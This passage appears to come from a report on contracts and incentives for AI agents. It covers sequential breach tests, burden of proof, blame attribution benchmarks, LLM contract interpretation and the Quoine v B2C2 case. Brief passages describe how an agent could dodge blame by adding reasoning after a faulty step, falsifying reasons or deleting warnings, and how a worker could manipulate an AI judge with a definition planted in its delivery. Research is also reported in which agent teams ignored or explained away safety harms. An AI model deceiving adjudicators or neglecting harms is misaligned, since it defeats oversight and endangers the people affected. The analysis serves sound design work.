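An agent that can follow its own score may become careless once the result of its review is certain. A worker with no failures after 17 jobs, which happens to 42% of careful workers, can be careless in the last three and still be sure of passing. A worker that has already failed four jobs will fail the review anyway, so it has no reason to be careful in the rest. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of successes above the quota and making the punishment longer for larger shortfalls. The buyer could also keep the results secret until the review, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that the gains from secrecy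 are small. Under their conditions, as the parties become more patient, inefficiency shrinks at about the same rate whether or not the results are secret.

### Excuses and the burden of proof

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. The clause matters most when a worker has promised a result, because a worker that promised only effort can miss the result without breaching the contract. The party relying on the clause usually has to prove that the event happened, that it caused the failure, and that reasonable steps would not have avoided it.

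The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the sequential test, a buyer that has to prove carelessness needs a score of 20, and one failed job gives it only 8. If the worker had to prove care to the same standard, it would need seven passes even if it never failed, and 30% of careful workers would fail at least one of their first seven jobs.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that put the burden on the provider whose quality is in doubt. The provider pays an entry fee and receives payments when a score measuring the evidence in its favour reaches set levels. If the fee is 10, the contract could pay 50 when the score reaches 10 and another 100 when it reaches 20. A poor-quality provider has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever earning the first payment and a 1 in 20 chance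 of earning the second. Its expected income is therefore at most 5 + 5 = 10, which is no more than the fee, so it cannot profit on average, even if it chooses when to stop.

For excuses, the burden should generally fall on the party that can obtain the evidence more cheaply.

| Excuse | Who should have to produce evidence | What the worker should save at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's database was down | The buyer, which holds the server log | Times of failed requests, error messages and its notice to the buyer |
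| The source files were damaged | The worker | An untouched copy of the files and a hash sent to the buyer before work starts |
| An outside service timed out or limited requests | The worker | The service's responses, each retry and any alternatives it tried |
| The model behind the worker changed | The worker's firm | The model version, the provider's notices and results on a fixed set of tasks before and after |

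The worker should report a problem as soon as it occurs, because a message sent before the worker knows whether the job has passed is better evidence than an excuse made after a failure. The worker should also record which steps the problem blocked, since an hour's outage doesn't explain why the worker skipped 400 records it had already downloaded. The output alone seldom shows whether a failure was a breach or bad luck. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text from a hosted model can show that the service differs from what the provider advertised, but not which component changed or whether anyone intended the change.

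A changed model will often be a weak excuse. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found no provider contract that guaranteed a stable model, but four of the six providers it examined offered fixed versions. A firm that instead used a general model name, which the provider can redirect to a newer model, accepted a risk it could have reduced. A fixed version does not remove the risk completely, since OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output.

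### When the old failure rates no longer apply

All these calculations assume that careful work keeps failing 5% of the time. Radner's proof similarly requires the random conditions in each period to be independent and to have the same probability distribution. If the buyer's source files became messier and careful work failed 15% of the time, an adjudicator using a threshold of four failures in 20 would wrongly find 35% of careful workers in breach. Reducing that to about 2% would require a threshold of seven, and the adjudicator would then miss a quarter of always-careless workers operating under the original conditions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of a system that can change, including the requests, the model, its tools and the rules governing its behaviour.

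The acceptance test may have changed instead. To check for this, Li proposes keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already graded and having the current AI judge rescore them regularly. A change in the worker cannot affect those examples, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. In Li's experiments, this method identified a silent change of judging model in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also set off the alarm for worse work, the method correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

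Old examples cannot show whether new jobs have become harder, so the buyer can give a random sample of the new records to a reference agent that it runs itself and knows is careful. If this agent also fails more often, the buyer should raise the threshold for everyone.

A worker's conduct can also change. After 50 careful jobs, its score in the sequential test would typically be so low that the worker could do about 35 careless jobs before the score reached 20. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 cuts this to about seven jobs at most. But resetting also removes the guarantee against false accusations, so the adjudicator should use a higher limit or treat an alarm as a reason to audit. The buyer should not update the normal failure rate from the worker's own recent results, because a worker that gradually became careless would then lower the standard for judging its work.

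## Finding which of several agents was in breach

An adjudicator may be certain that someone broke a contract without knowing who. Suppose the records job now needs two workers. The first checks the records against their sources and lists the errors, and the second uses the list to correct the database. Each can be careful at a cost of 6 or careless at a cost of 1. The job passes the acceptance test 95% of the time if both are careful and 60% of the time if either is careless. After enough failures, the adjudicator can conclude that someone was careless, but the failures look the same whichever worker it was.

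### Why a shared test cannot identify the offender

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, call the missing property pairwise identifiability. Roughly, it holds when one party's misconduct leaves a different pattern of evidence from the other's, even if either misbehaves only some of the time. It is separate from detectability, which concerns whether the evidence reveals a deviation at all.

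To check the condition, list how often each test result follows from each worker's conduct while the other worker is careful.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| First worker careful | 95% | 5% |
| First worker careless | 60% | 40% |
| Second worker careful | 95% | 5% |
| Second worker careless | 60% | 40% |

The rank of such a table is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others. If Π₁ holds the first worker's rows, Π₂ the second's, and Π₁₂ all four, the condition is

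rank(Π₁₂) = rank(Π₁) + rank(Π₂) − 1

Each worker's rows have rank 2, so the full table needs rank 3. A pass/fail test gives the table only two columns, which limits its rank to 2, so no such test can meet the condition here. Different pass rates would not help: if the second worker's carelessness lowered the pass rate only to 70%, the first worker could produce the same rate by being careless in 71% of jobs.

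When the condition holds, parties in a long relationship can punish one member by moving money or future business to another, so the punishment wastes nothing. When it fails, they may have to punish everyone, as the cartel in Green and Porter's model does when it starts a price war.

### Fines that only move between the workers

As in the one-worker job, each worker must be 14.29 worse off when the job fails than when it passes, or it will save 5 by being careless. Together they must therefore be 28.57 worse off. But if money only moves between the two workers, their losses always add up to zero, so a fine of 14.29 on the first worker would pay the second 14.29 for a failed job.

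Holmström (1982) proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. If team members divide exactly what they produce among themselves, each supplies all of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort adds, so they work too little. His remedy is an outsider who takes money from the team when output falls short. He argued that this is a more basic reason for a firm to have an outside owner than the need to monitor workers.

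The zero-sum transfers in *Get It in Writing* work because the contract reads each agent's action and can fine the one in breach. If the contract could read only a shared pass/fail result, no transfer between two agents, however large, could make both of them careful.

The buyer is the obvious outside recipient of the fines. Each worker can pay it 14.29 after a failure, well within a bond of 20. Two careful workers would pay a combined 1.43 per job on average, which the buyer could return through higher fees. But the buyer would then receive 28.57 whenever a job failed. If it supplies the source files, it could profit by sending messy ones. It could also bribe a worker to be careless, an objection Eswaran and Kotwal raised in 1984. With fines set at exactly 14.29, a tiny bribe would be enough, and the buyer would collect an extra 10 in fines on average, before subtracting its loss from the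 worse records. Sending the fines to a charity removes the buyer's incentive to do either, but the workers and the buyer together then lose an average of 1.43 per job.

Shared fines can also fail to make workers careful. A worker that expects the other to be careless cannot improve the pass rate by being careful, so it will be careless too, however large the fine.

Checking the first worker's list at the midpoint solves both problems. Suppose the list passes 95% of the time if the first worker was careful and 60% if it was careless.

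| | Midpoint check fails | Final test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 5% |
| Only the first worker careless | 40% | 40% |
| Only the second worker careless | 5% | 40% |

The two kinds of carelessness now leave different patterns, so even a zero-sum contract can work. The first worker pays the second 28.57 if the midpoint check fails, and the second pays the first 14.29 if the final test fails. A careless first worker saves 5, but on average it pays 10 more in fines and receives only 5 more from the second. A careless second worker saves 5 and pays 5 more. Each breaks even, so slightly larger fines would make care strictly better for both. The first worker also prefers to be careful even if it expects the second to be careless. The first worker's fine of 28.57 exceeds its bond, but if the buyer received the fines, 14.29 from each worker would be enough.

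### Four standards of responsibility

People can disagree about who was responsible even when they have a complete record of what happened. Suppose the first worker swaps the day and month in 40 dates, reading 3 April as 4 March. The contract requires the second worker to check a sample of the list against the sources before using it. That check would have exposed the mistake, but the second worker skips it, and the buyer rejects the job.

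| Standard | Who is responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First error | First worker | It misread the dates before anything else went wrong |
| Last missed chance to correct | Second worker | It had a duty to check and could still have saved the job |
| But-for cause | Both | The job would have succeeded if either had done its part |
| Shapley shares | Half each | Neither fault does any harm without the other |

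An agent's Shapley share is the harm its fault adds, averaged over every order in which the faults could be introduced. Here the fault introduced second adds all the harm, and each worker's fault comes second in half of the orders, so each worker's share is half the harm.

Benchmarks that test how well AI judges assign blame use different standards. Who&When (2025) counts the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run as the correct answer, which here is the first worker's. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching an error and could still have done so, the correct answer is that agent, here the second worker. The same verdict about a failure could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

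The but-for standard can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose the second worker does check the dates, but misses the errors and then damages 40 other records. Correcting either worker's mistakes alone would still leave a bad job, so neither is a but-for cause. Shapley shares still give each worker half, but calculating them exactly can take a lot of computation, because it has to cover every combination of faults, and ten agents have 1,024 combinations. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes a method that combines Shapley shares for agents with a search for the critical step.

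Fault is especially hard to divide between a planner and the agent that carries out its plan. In an example from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a task specifies a five-minute walk. The planning agent notes this limit but the browsing agent overlooks it, and it is unclear which is at fault. When agents are stuck in a loop, the paper assigns responsibility to the planner if it keeps issuing the same instruction after repeated errors, and to the other agent if it still fails when the planner offers workable alternatives.

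A contract can use one standard for fines and another for compensation. If only the last missed chance counted, the first worker could be careless and rely on the second to catch its mistakes. It is better to fine each worker for breaching its own duty, whether or not the breach caused the failure, and to use Shapley shares to divide any compensation among those in breach.

### Testing a cause by replay

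The but-for standard depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which an investigator can sometimes test. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaces one action, and lets the same agent continue, five times in all. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates. If four of five corrected runs succeed and one of five placebo runs does, the effect is 60 percentage points.

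The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures by single agents doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points on average, but there were five failures that no model could repair. Even a successful repair does not prove a breach, because correcting a later step may rescue the job even though the agent did nothing wrong there. The adjudicator still has to know what the contract required at that step.

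The replay must also match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states in a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tool failure rate was 5% and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved files omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. An expert therefore can't prove that a replay reproduces the disputed job by showing only that several replays agree. None of the differences changed the final result, but they could matter in a dispute about a particular step.

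### How accurately judges assign blame

Most of the evidence comes from asking a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Who&When was the first such study and used 184 failures. Models that saw only what the agents had written named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21% of these failures were too ambiguous for developers to assign blame reliably from such records.

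TraceElephant (April 2026) is a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate parts for planning and using tools. Its records include each agent's instructions and everything it received. A judge that could search these records and knew the correct answer to the task named the agent responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the correct answer, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

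| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and the ability to replay steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Removing the inputs hurt results almost as much as removing both the inputs and the system description. Without the inputs, a judge cannot tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Replay mainly helped the judge find the step where the error occurred. In one of the systems, early errors were harder to trace than late ones. The judge found the right step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run and 52% of those that began in the last third. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

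Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree too. When TraceElephant's annotators worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent responsible and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had helped cause each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which left more room to disagree than naming a single step would. The researchers suggest that the experts had different ideas of the correct way to do the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code. A contract can settle such questions in advance, so there should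 be less disagreement about breach than about the cause of a failure.

The newest figures are higher, but they depend heavily on the kind of failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs, the points where one agent relies on another's work. Its system estimates which earlier messages each decision used, then checks whether the agent misread a correct source, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The system then makes a final judgement based on the whole record, which can overrule these findings. Across five sets of failures, it named the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, without access to the correct answers.

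Two of those sets come from the same multi-agent system, Magentic-One. BLADE found the right step in 31% of the failures that arose naturally and in 81% of those that researchers created by inserting an error. The failures with inserted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's builders insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This gives each failure a known cause, but the error may stand out more than an ordinary mistake would. The 31% figure is therefore probably the better guide for a real dispute.

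Judges can also score well without working out which step was at fault. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis that found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. *ReplayRCA* does not reward that shortcut, as a strong model lost 17 points when it could correct only the last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on one benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning after the faulty step. The judges had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. An agent might exploit this to avoid blame by adding reasoning after its faulty step.

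The agents in these benchmarks are trying to cooperate, and none of the benchmarks measures how well a judge can find an agent that is hiding a breach. Such an agent could falsify its reasons, delete a warning or arrange for the error to surface in another agent's work. In most benchmarks, the judge also looks for a single culprit. But BLAME, a benchmark in *POIROT* (2026), includes cases with several agents at fault and gives credit only for identifying all of them and no others.

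Even a mediocre judge can be useful in the two-worker job. Suppose there is no midpoint check, and when a job fails, the worker the judge blames pays a fine to the other. If the judge is right 66% of the time, a careless worker pays the fine in 26.4% of jobs and receives it in 13.6%. If both workers are careful, the judge blames them equally often and the payments cancel out on average. To deter carelessness, the fine must therefore be at least 5 ÷ (0.264 − 0.136), or about 39, which is almost twice the bond. For a fine of 20 to be enough, the judge would have to be right slightly more than 81% of the time.

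### When nobody takes responsibility for the whole job

A team can also fail even when every agent does the task it was given. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both.

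Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

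Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and so to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

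This is fairly good evidence for the researchers' explanation, but they did not assign these behaviours at random, and the model that identified them in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The explanation also fits the news task less well, and all the agents were Claude models.

Several obvious fixes did not reliably close the gap, including having agents review one another's work and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, a programmer authorized to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams' results back to about the level of a single agent's.

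The failure of shared responsibility here shows that a contract made up only of separate tasks can leave an important duty unassigned. If eight programmers each deliver a working part but the whole program misses patients, the buyer may have no breach to claim. The failure does not refute Holmström's case for fining everyone, because these agents had no money at stake.

### Clauses that make blame easier to assign

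1. **One party answers for the whole result.** Give it authority to test and change every part, and let it recover money from the others. In the two-worker job, with no midpoint check, a lead worker would need to post a bond of at least 28.57 and be able to recover 14.29 from the other worker.
2. **Every handoff has its own test.** The receiving agent accepts or rejects the work by a deadline. If it accepts, it takes responsibility for defects that the agreed check would have revealed, but not for hidden ones.
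3. **Each duty to check has a named owner.** The contract says what that agent must compare and how large a sample it must use. An agent without such a duty is not in breach for failing to notice someone else's mistake.
4. **The record includes what each agent received.** An agent can then prove that it never got a warning.
5. **Fines and compensation follow separate rules.** Each agent pays a fixed fine for its own breach, and the agents in breach divide the buyer's loss by Shapley shares, or equally if calculating the shares would cost too much.
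6. **A disputed claim about cause needs a replay where one is possible.** The party making the claim shows that the replay matches the original run and compares its correction with a placebo. A judging model's opinion can help to choose which step to replay, but should not be enough to take a bond.
7. **The contract says who pays when nobody can find the cause.** Reid and colleagues note that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The parties can agree in advance to pay equal, capped amounts.
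8. **No agent profits when another takes the blame.** A worker that collects the other's fine has a reason to plant an error or withhold a warning. Unless a handoff test makes the breach clear, the fine should go to someone who can't influence either the work or the verdict.

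## Writing and interpreting terms in ordinary language

An adjudicator can know exactly what an agent did and still not know whether it breached the contract, if the parties disagree about what the words required. Suppose the contract for the records job requires the worker to "check each record against its source". The worker's log shows that it compared the names and addresses in all 1,000 records but ignored the phone numbers. The buyer accepts that the log is complete and accurate, but the parties disagree about whether checking a record means checking every field in it.

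The Legal Context Protocol can show which text the parties accepted, but that may not help here because both sides rely on the same text. Messages from the negotiation are more useful. If the buyer had asked for a price "for all twelve fields", its reading would be much stronger.

### Vague, ambiguous, missing and conflicting terms

Disputes about meaning have several causes, which need different repairs.

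| Problem | Example of a contract | What the parties might dispute | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: a word has borderline cases | "Correct every serious error in the records." | Whether a misspelt street name is serious | A threshold, or examples on both sides of the line |
| Ambiguity: the words have two distinct meanings | "Deliver the records by midnight on Friday." | Whether Friday's midnight comes at its start or its end | A definition |
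| Gap: no term covers the situation | "Change each record to match its source." | What to do when two sources differ | A default rule |
| Conflict: the worker cannot obey both terms | "Delete all customer data after delivery and keep full logs for a year." | What to do with logs that contain customer data | An order of priority |

Ambiguity is usually the easiest problem to fix, because the parties often agree once someone points out the two meanings. Vagueness is harder to fix, because the words that define a threshold can have borderline cases of their own. Even a careful definition of "serious error" also doesn't help a worker whose sources conflict.

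### The same bargain in data and in words

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the form of a contract affects how well AI agents cooperate. In its game, CT-Bench, two players start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two squares are green, seven of the others are red and seven are blue. To move onto a square, a player gives up a chip of that colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and the other with 14 blue and 2 green. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves 10 chips, so the best score without help is 20 + (10 × 5) = 70.

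The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can reach the goal with its own chips. On another 20, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only one player needs help. In the main version of the game, the players can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but they can break these promises.

Before play starts, the agents have up to eight turns to negotiate a binding contract, which takes one of three forms:

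- In a programmatic trading contract, the agents agree which squares each will pay for. A judging model turns the agreement into structured data, both agents approve it, and the game then transfers the chips automatically.
- In a natural-language trading contract, the agents make the same kind of bargain, but the whole negotiation serves as the contract. Each turn, the judging model rereads it and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
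- In a programmatic points contract, each agent promises the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal.

Six models, all from 2025, played against copies of themselves. On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 79% of games with programmatic trading contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with natural-language contracts.

It would be easy to conclude that the judge kept misreading the natural-language contracts. But Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves that the judge approved, and in each case it had confused a square with a nearby one. (This check does not show how often the judge refused a move that the contract did cover.)

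They attribute this to the agents relying too heavily on the contract. Both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player, but each player needed 2, so the players had to make further promises to cover the rest. They proposed 1.4 such arrangements per game under natural-language contracts and 3.0 under programmatic ones, and accepted 0.7 and 1.4 respectively. Models that declined a trade cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under programmatic ones. The gap between 46% and 79% therefore mainly reflects how much the agents traded, and does not measure how often models misjudge ordinary language.

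It is less clear why the natural-language contracts had this effect. The programmatic version gave each agent a short list to approve, which may have made a missing square easier to notice, while the natural-language version left the agents with a long conversation. A short summary in plain English might have worked as well as structured data.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table gives the average score per player on the boards where each needed the other.

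| Model | No contract | Natural-language contract | Programmatic trading contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 5.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

A natural-language contract can be far better than none when the parties don't keep their promises. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises across all the boards, and even a natural-language contract raised its score about sevenfold. Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its promises without a contract and achieved the best possible joint result, so a contract could only have made that result worse.

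Specific terms also exposed mistakes while the agents were negotiating. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the opening offer included a red chip for a blue square, where the chip would have been useless. The other agent noticed because the offer named the square and the colour. A promise to "help you across the board" would have hidden the error.

### How consistently models read a contract

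The judge in CT-Bench had the fairly easy task of deciding whether the agents had agreed to cover a particular square. Everyday words can be much harder to interpret. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short disputes about insurance contracts. In one, the model has to decide whether a policy that covers car accessories covers a damaged satellite navigation device. The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways that should all have led to the same decision. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same decision under every wording.

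Their counts show how often each wording led a model to a different decision from the one it reached under most of the nine.

| Question put to the model | Went against the model's majority decision |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | 24% |
| Choose an option, with "not covered" listed first | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
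| Choose an option, with "covered" listed first | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

Some of these questions would confuse people too, especially the double negative. But even swapping the order of two options made a difference. Changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" decisions by 44 percentage points for the largest Llama model, and by 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

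GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but 18% of its answers still went against its own majority decision. The researchers also compared the models with about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view at most 83% of the time, and only when the researchers used the people's answers to choose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority view 61% of the time. In one dispute, the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A bathtub full of paint had cracked, and the paint had damaged the walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy applied, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

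These figures probably overstate the problem for current models. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models that, apart from GPT-4, had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, and judged them on the first word of their answer. Models that reason before answering may be much more consistent. The results are a good reason to test an interpreter before relying on it, though they don't reliably predict how often a new model's answers will change.

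Even identical wording may not get consistent answers from a model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 questions based on real cases between two parties. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with the randomness setting at zero.

Inconsistent interpretation has the same effect on incentives as inaccurate evidence. Suppose the buyer in the records job audits at random, the audits establish the facts perfectly, and the judging model misreads the contract 18% of the time. Careless workers then lose the bond in 82% of their audits, and careful workers lose it in 18% of theirs. To deter carelessness, the buyer must audit 5 ÷ (0.64 × 20) = 39% of jobs, compared with 25% if the model never misread the contract. Audits cost 1.56 per job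 instead of 1, and a careful worker loses an average of 1.41 per job to misreadings.

The errors may also not be random. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. A party that writes the question after a dispute starts could do the same, so the contract should set the question's wording in advance.

Even a perfectly consistent interpreter can mislead. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US insurance case that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked a language model for the word's ordinary meaning. Asking a model assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. Much of the existing criticism addresses only the second assumption. If ordinary readers split 55 to 45, a model that always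 gives the majority answer hides how unclear the term is. The split matters for penalties, because a worker that chose the minority reading may have acted in good faith, in which case it might have to redo the work but shouldn't lose its bond.

### AI judges of meaning

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes AI judges because an ordinary smart contract cannot assess the quality of complex work. It also suggests that an agent should forfeit its deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. "Negligently" is vague, so the overseer would have to decide what counts as negligence as well as what the agent did.

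The paper says that AI judges need robust protection against manipulation, should come from independent bodies and should undergo strict performance assessments. The judge reads material that the worker wrote, so a worker could try to manipulate it by adding a note to the delivery that defines "serious error" as only a wrong customer name. The judge should therefore take definitions only from the signed contract and treat everything in the delivered work as evidence. Performance tests should include borderline cases and reworded questions, since a judge that does well on clear cases may still be erratic on disputed ones.

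The proposed judge returns only pass or fail, which is a weakness when a term's meaning is in doubt. VeriCUA's results showed that an auditor makes fewer false accusations when it can abstain, and the same should be true of an interpreter. If the judge could also return "unclear", the contract could apply a default reading or send the question to a person.

### An abnormal price agreed by two programs

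Courts may refuse to enforce a bargain if one side knew that the other had made it by mistake, so they sometimes have to decide what a party knew. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the contracts were between computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where its own program made about 98% of the market-making trades, which keep a supply of offers available to other users. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords without making the necessary changes to this program. The program stopped placing new offers for one pair of currencies, and the existing offers gradually ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

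B2C2, a trading firm, had software that needed a price to keep working. When the exchange, Quoine, had too few offers to supply one, the software used a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate, receiving roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine asked the court to read in a term that would let it reverse trades made at abnormal prices because of a technical failure. The court refused because it implies a term only when the parties left a gap by not thinking about an issue, and this contract already dealt with reversals. Quoine had also posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not told users that the notice changed their contract. The court added that the notice would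 not have applied anyway, because both sides' orders had gone through exactly as programmed.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of it and behaved unconscionably. No person at either firm knew about these trades as they happened. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the trades.

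The majority asked whether B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

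One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. This was easy to answer, because B2C2 itself emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought the law should let Quoine undo such an obvious error when doing so harmed no third party. His test deals better with the absurd result, but it makes an automated trade less certain, because a court could later review it in light of facts that neither program considered.

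The majority's test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the person who writes its instructions can't predict exactly what it will agree to. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose mental state counts when such a system makes a contract without a person involved at the time. The instructions may show what the operator intended. The agent's log may show that it recognised a price as a mistake and accepted it anyway, but *Quoine* does not settle whether the operator would be treated as knowing this. The parties can settle it themselves by agreeing that each firm is responsible for whatever its agent's log shows the agent recognised.

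### What fills the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts between people work despite their gaps because people rely on norms and institutions outside the text. They give the example of a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase, because her contract effectively contains an implied term about it. She knows that if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or face criticism, and she might also feel ashamed.

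Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming a community's norms into an AI system is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, people may not care about the vase, but if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care a great deal. An agent therefore has to predict what the community would condemn in the circumstances, and it needs a reason to avoid doing it.

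The law and the customs of a trade can supply norms between two AI agents because they apply to the firms behind the agents. They are a useful backstop, but going to court over a contract worth 10 makes no sense. Many questions about agents also have no established custom yet, such as how many times a worker should retry a failed download.

The agents' training is another source. Since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2019, language models have learned from vast amounts of text how people expect one another to behave, and many would probably avoid the vase without a specific rule. But agents from different developers may have learned different defaults, and the insurance experiments show that a model may not apply what it has learned consistently. An agent's knowledge of a norm also doesn't give the firm that owns it a reason to follow the norm when breaking it would save money.

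For small contracts, the marketplace where the agents meet is probably the most practical place to set default rules. It can publish rules for every contract, such as which source prevails when two conflict, and enforce them with bonds or exclusion. Both agents can read these rules before they agree on a price. The main risk is that the marketplace will favour its largest customers, so the parties should be able to replace any default with a term of their own.

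### A drafting procedure

1. Define every word that affects payment in terms of something the adjudicator can check. In the records job, "check" could mean comparing all twelve fields with the source file, and "serious error" could mean any error in a name, address or account number. Give a time zone for each deadline.
2. Agree on test cases before work starts. The parties could choose 20 records, including several borderline ones, and sign the correct decision for each. If they disagree about a case, they have found a dispute while it is still cheap to settle.
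3. Write default rules for gaps that are easy to foresee, such as missing sources, conflicting sources and late data. Say which terms take priority in a conflict. Add a general default for everything else, such as leaving the record unchanged and flagging it.
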